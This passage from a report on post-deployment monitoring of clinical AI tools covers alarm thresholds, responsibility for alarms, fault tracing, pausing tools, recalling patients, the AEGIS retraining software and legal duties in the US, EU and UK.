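|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tool, integrity | Missing blood results at each clinic, daily | Above 10% (normally 2%) | IT lead | Warn the clinic and trace the data feed |
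| Risk tool, performance | Missed cases, monthly | Running total above 4 | Data scientist | Check the inputs, then review the missed cases |
| Risk tool, impact | Flagged patients examined within two weeks, quarterly | Below 80% | Clinical lead | Find out why, and consider withdrawing the tool |
| Note tool, integrity | Model version, daily | Any change | IT lead | Rerun a fixed set of cases with known answers |
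| Note tool, performance | Supported share of statements, monthly | Below 85% (normally 90%) | Clinical lead | Warn users and review the unsupported statements |
| Note tool, impact | Time clinicians spend on notes, quarterly | No saving | Clinical lead | Ask users, and consider ending the contract |

Impact is the hardest of these to judge, because a hospital rarely has a published benefit to compare its results with. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports on a study of 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2025. Researchers had evaluated only three of them for outcomes such as death or readmission. Keyes and colleagues also warn that parts of a hospital may define success differently. An emergency department might want fewer false alarms from a sepsis tool, while the sepsis committee wants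 fewer missed cases.

### Who receives the alarm

The US Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organizations that make three people jointly responsible for each model: a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. This makes sense because an alarm's cause could lie in any of their fields. But if an alarm goes to all three, each may assume that another is handling it. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) recommends a single named steward for each model, plus a board of senior clinical, data, IT and safety staff. The two arrangements are compatible if the steward gets every alarm and calls on the others.

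Frequent checks can produce more false alarms than staff will act on. According to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, Duke's health system had 52 models under its governance framework when it published the framework. Suppose each model has four checks, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per run. If staff run the checks monthly, they get about two false alarms a month. If they run them daily with the same limits, they get about 62, and the stewards will probably start to ignore them as nurses ignore sepsis alerts.

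Staff who notice a problem also need a clear way to report it. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, which developed a checklist for Britain's National Health Service (NHS), found that unclear routes for reporting disagreement between clinicians and AI were a recurrent problem. A nurse may notice that a tool has stopped sending alerts on her ward before the fault shows up on any chart, but she has to know whom to call.

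### Finding the cause

It is best to start with the checks that take minutes. Suppose the steward of the risk tool sees that its flags have fallen from 500 a month to 333. Breaking the count down by clinic shows that one clinic has no flags and the others have as many as before. That clinic's inputs contain no blood results, and the IT department confirms that it changed the interface the week before. The investigation could be over in a day without anyone reviewing a patient.

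If flags had fallen by a third at all three clinics on the same day, the steward would suspect a new model version or a changed threshold and call the vendor. A slow fall at all three would suggest a change in the patients or in how doctors order tests. If the inputs and flags look normal but the tool misses more cases, clinicians have to review those cases, because the relation between inputs and outcomes may have changed. Kopanitsa's results also support checking for missing inputs early.

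An alarm can result from a problem with the label rather than the model. Mayo Clinic's Control Tower, in use since 2018, estimates which inpatients need palliative care by predicting which ones will get a palliative care consultation. If the palliative care team lost a doctor and saw fewer patients, the model would appear to overestimate the need, even though the need hadn't changed. Only someone who knows about the vacancy can interpret that alarm correctly, which is a good reason to have a clinical lead.

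### Restricting the tool or switching it off

DiMe's escalation plan is to pause the model, then recalibrate it, and finally retire it. A pause can be limited to some sites. In the three-clinic example, each clinic has about 67 patients with the disease a month, and the tool normally finds 40 of them. Suppose doctors who know they have no tool would find 23, while doctors who trust the tool no longer look for the disease in unflagged patients.

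| Decision | Found at the affected clinic | Found at the other two | Total out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the tool on everywhere | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Switch it off everywhere | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| Switch it off at the affected clinic | 23 | 80 | 103 |

Switching the tool off everywhere is the worst choice here, though it may look the most cautious, unless nobody knows the cause and the same failure could happen at the other clinics. The figure of 23 also depends on doctors still knowing how to work without the tool, and they may not after several years of using it.

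Staff have to know that the tool is off, or the shutdown would itself be a kind of silent failure. The screen should display a notice in place of the score. The model can keep running in the background, as in a silent trial, so that investigators still get data.

A hospital should decide in advance what would make it stop using a tool, and put that limit in writing. After an alarm, the people who introduced the tool have an incentive to explain the figures away, and a written limit makes that harder. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* applied its checklist to two NHS deployments and found that monitoring and stop rules were among the less complete areas at launch. The steward also needs authority to pause the tool without anyone else's approval. If only a board that meets monthly can pause it, the fault could affect another 3,300 patients at one clinic before the next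 meeting.

### Tracing and telling patients

Published guidance on this step seems scarce, and AI monitoring frameworks mostly cover the model. The QRISK2 repair, which included recalculated scores and lists of patients to review, is still a useful precedent.

Suppose the fault at the one clinic lasted three months and affected 10,000 patients. If the hospital logged the runs and the laboratory still has the blood results, the hospital can rerun the model with the correct inputs. The model would flag about 500 patients, about 120 of whom have the disease. Staff can start with those 500, leaving out anyone since diagnosed. The repaired tool would still give low scores to another 80 patients with the disease, so the hospital shouldn't tell the remaining 9,500 that they are healthy. Without the old inputs, the hospital would have to consider all 10,000.

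The 500 patients need to know that they should have had an examination and that the hospital is offering one now. The case for writing to the rest is less clear. A letter would be honest, but it could frighten thousands of people whose care would have been the same without the fault. In the breast-screening incident, officials announced a figure about 90 times too high before they understood the fault. A hospital should therefore establish who was affected before it announces the failure publicly, but it shouldn't delay calling the patients at highest risk.

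### Bringing the tool back

After a repair, the hospital can run the tool silently to check that the fault is gone. The affected clinic should produce between five and six flags a day. If it produces none in two days, the repair has almost certainly failed, because the chance of that happening with a working tool is about 1 in 70,000.

Confirming that sensitivity has recovered takes much longer, because it requires about as many confirmed cases as detecting a decline. The hospital therefore usually has to bring the tool back before confirming this. That is reasonable if the cause was a broken input that has been repaired and the tool now gives correct scores for the patients it got wrong. The repaired tool may still be somewhat worse than the original, as the kidney model in Toronto was.

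If the patients have changed, there may be nothing to repair, and the developer has to replace the model. That decision requires comparing the new version with the old one.

### AEGIS: separate decisions about the old and new model

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) presents software from the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm that makes this comparison automatically. Each time new data arrive, the software retrains the model and tests the new version on a fixed set of patients. In the paper's sepsis experiment, that set had 4,067 patients, and the software applied these rules in order.

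1. **Reject** the new version if its sensitivity is below 0.65.
2. **Send it to clinicians for review** if its sensitivity is below 0.66 or its specificity (the share of patients without sepsis whom it correctly doesn't flag) is below 0.60, or if it has become worse than the original model by more than a tolerance of 0.015.
3. **Approve it conditionally** if the drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70.
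4. **Approve it** if it passes all the checks.

The drift score measures how much the inputs have changed. It appears to be the share of the 34 monitored inputs whose distribution differs significantly from the reference, because the reported score of 0.412 equals 14/34. Separately from these decisions, the software raises an alarm if the version already in use is at risk. Afdideh and colleagues first ran six rounds on ordinary data from one hospital, and all six ended in approval. They then created five difficult or recovering situations.

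| Round | New data | Sensitivity of the new version | Drift score | Decision on the new version | Alarm about the version in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Patients from another hospital | 0.809 | 0.412 | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Clean data, but training data contaminated with another site's | 0.702 | 0.000 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 0.697 | 1.000 | Approval | Yes |
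| 9 | Clean data | 0.824 | 0.029 | Approval | No |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted labels and inputs | 0.428 | 1.000 | Rejection | Yes |

In round 10 the hospital has no good option, because the new version is unsafe and the old one is at risk too. The software can identify this situation, but people have to decide whether to work without the tool. The new version's sensitivity had fallen from 0.723 to 0.428, but its AUROC was still 0.912, compared with 0.922 for the original, so a rule based only on AUROC would probably have approved it.

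The decision in round 8 is harder to defend, because the software approved a version with a sensitivity of 0.697 after sending one with 0.702 to clinicians a round earlier. A detail of the comparison may explain this, but a hospital using such software would want to know that detail. A moderate drift score also makes an approval conditional, but a score above 0.90 doesn't, because it counts towards the alarm instead. Afdideh and colleagues argue that danger from the old version strengthens the case for releasing the new one. That holds only if the new version works on the changed patient population, and a fixed test set of earlier patients can't show that.

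The team designed these rounds to trigger particular decisions, so they show that the rules work as written but not how well the software detects real problems. A separate test used real differences between two hospitals. In batches of 500 patients, the drift score always distinguished the second hospital from the first. It raised no false alarms in 100 batches from the first hospital, which is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The score covers only changes in inputs, so it would miss the antibiotic resistance in the earlier example. Afdideh and colleagues describe their limits as illustrative and require a hazard analysis before anyone uses such limits in care.

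### How common monitoring is

Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a post-launch surveillance plan. This figure doesn't show how many tools are actually monitored, because a hospital may monitor a tool whose developer has no plan, and a developer may not carry out the plan it has.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals, in which 58.1% did some monitoring after launch in 2024. Most of those hospitals did not check continuously for drift. The paper also mistakenly calls the 47.4% that didn't evaluate accuracy after launch a majority. A hospital that checked one of its ten tools once might count as monitoring, so the share of tools monitored regularly is probably well below 58%.

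TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 US health leaders in May and June 2026. Of the leaders whose organizations had installed AI tools from outside vendors, 92% said they evaluated those tools. Much of this testing took place before launch, and the leaders disagreed about what "validation" meant. For some it included watching for drift, while for others it meant checking that a workflow functioned.

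*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments, none of which reported a formal mechanism for ongoing oversight by clinicians. This doesn't establish Yesil's conclusion that monitoring after launch was entirely absent, because the review covered only what researchers reported, and a paper about a launch may leave out what the hospital did a year later. The sample is also small. If one in five deployments had such a mechanism, a random sample of 12 would still contain none about 7% of the time.

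Interviews support the view that monitoring is limited. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports that most institutions or research groups used improvised methods. One informatics chief recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the first improvement was to check each model once a year. Another participant's hospital compared a tool's performance with the published figures at some later point. An annual check could miss a fault like the one at the three clinics for up to a year.

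There is no shortage of advice. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* found that 16 of 19 governance frameworks emphasize maintenance and monitoring.

### Who is legally obliged to monitor

The law mostly places these duties on manufacturers, and much of what applies to hospitals is guidance or hasn't taken effect.

| | Binding now | Adopted, not yet applicable | Guidance or proposals |
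|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Device manufacturers report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | – | FDA guidance on planned model changes; professional frameworks for hospitals |
| European Union | Device manufacturers carry out post-market surveillance | AI Act duties for providers and hospitals | Joint guidance on how the AI Act and device law fit together |
| United Kingdom | Device manufacturers carry out post-market surveillance | – | 44 recommendations that the government has accepted |

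In the United States, the FDA relies heavily on reports of individual incidents. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the agency's database of these reports. According to a summary by Afdideh and colleagues, the database held 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on more than 800 AI devices, about one per device. A gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as an adverse event, so nobody has to report it.

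The FDA's August 2025 guidance lets a manufacturer submit a plan describing future changes to a model and the criteria for making them. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission. This makes it easier to repair a declining model, but the guidance isn't binding and doesn't specify what loss of accuracy should trigger a repair. The agency has also published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that covers monitoring after sale, and TechTarget reports that the agency invited comments until October 19, 2026.

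Many tools never go through the FDA. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) notes that Epic's sepsis score, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an outside evaluation, was decision support software that the FDA had not cleared, so only hospitals governed it. Stanford Medicine (2026) reports that the agency has signalled looser oversight of some decision support software, which would leave more monitoring to hospitals. The American Medical Association's October 2026 framework for AI agents in clinical roles recommends continued reassessment, but it is not binding, as Kallur points out in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*.

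In the European Union, the Medical Devices Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. The AI Act adds duties that will apply to most medical AI from August 2028. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them, and Article 26 requires hospitals to monitor how the systems operate and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes that monitoring under Article 72 also cover late diagnoses, subgroups and how often physicians override the tool, although the Act itself does not list these. It also suggests that contracts divide the work between provider and hospital.

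In Great Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to run a surveillance system for their medical devices. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published 44 recommendations in September 2026, and the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) accepts all of them. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that the response changes no law immediately, though stronger checks after sale are among the MHRA's ten priorities for the next year.

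Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* summarizes 761 responses to the Commission's call for evidence. The responses showed that many clinicians in Britain didn't know that the Yellow Card scheme, the national system for reporting suspected problems with medicines and devices, covers AI devices. Between 77% and 88% of each group of respondents considered the legal framework for liability insufficient or full of significant gaps.

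### Who should do the work and pay for it

IHI says that most health systems don't yet have the staff or money to monitor AI comprehensively. If a hospital with 52 models reviewed 725 patients per model, the sample size in the earlier example, every quarter, and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take about 25,000 hours a year, or the work of some 14 full-time clinicians. Hospitals are unlikely to pay for this, so they have to choose which tools to monitor closely.

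*Large language models require a new form of oversight* proposes monitoring capabilities that many tools share, such as summarizing, instead of monitoring every task separately. Only the riskiest uses would still need individual monitoring. This could save a lot of work, but a model that summarizes most records well may still fail on one department's notes, just as the no-show model failed on evening appointments.

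Vendors know when they change a model and can see how it behaves at many hospitals, but they usually don't learn which patients turned out to be ill. Hospitals have the diagnoses but often can't inspect the model. In a policy brief, Fang and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring vendors to set up monitoring. Vendors have the technical staff to do this and would include the cost in the product's price. But a vendor has a commercial reason not to find that its product has deteriorated, and it would still need patient outcome data from the hospital.

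Contracts could require vendors and hospitals to share what each knows about a deployed system. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* describes the British Commission's recommendation that manufacturers and healthcare providers set out their responsibilities in contracts. The vendor could agree to announce updates and supply the inputs behind each score, and the hospital could agree to send back confirmed diagnoses. Large hospitals can negotiate such terms, but small ones may have to sign the standard contract.

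The American Medical Association's framework would assign accountability by each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that standard, the vendor should be accountable for an unannounced update, and the hospital for a data feed that its IT department broke. The framework is less helpful when a new group of patients moves into the area, because nobody caused the change and each party could have detected part of it.

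### Shared monitoring

A small hospital may have neither the staff nor enough cases to monitor a tool on its own, so several proposals would move part of the work to a shared service. Two of the 19 frameworks in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* call for a national system to monitor safety after sale. In England, Leeds Teaching Hospitals describes FAMOS, the federated monitoring service, as a way for hospitals to monitor tools from several vendors in one system. In a federated service, patient data stay at each hospital and only results leave it, which partly addresses privacy concerns.

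A shared service can also locate faults that a single hospital or vendor couldn't. If three vendors' X-ray tools all change their behaviour at the same hospital on the same day, the scanner is the likely cause. A change in one vendor's tool at every hospital on the same day probably means the vendor has updated it.

Pooling cases speeds up detection only when the fault is widespread. If a tool's sensitivity fell from 80% to 70% at ten hospitals with two confirmed cases a month each, they would notice in about five and a half months by pooling their cases, while one hospital alone would need about four and a half years. But if sensitivity fell at only one of the ten, the combined figure would drop to 79%, and the service would need about 10,000 cases, or more than 40 years, to notice. It would therefore have to check missing inputs and alert counts separately for each hospital.

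A central service would also need every hospital to follow the same definitions, but hospitals differ in how they diagnose and record sepsis. It could create a false sense of security if local staff assumed that somebody else was watching. An analyst at a national centre can see that a clinic's flags have stopped, but someone at the hospital has to find the broken interface, warn the doctors and call the patients.
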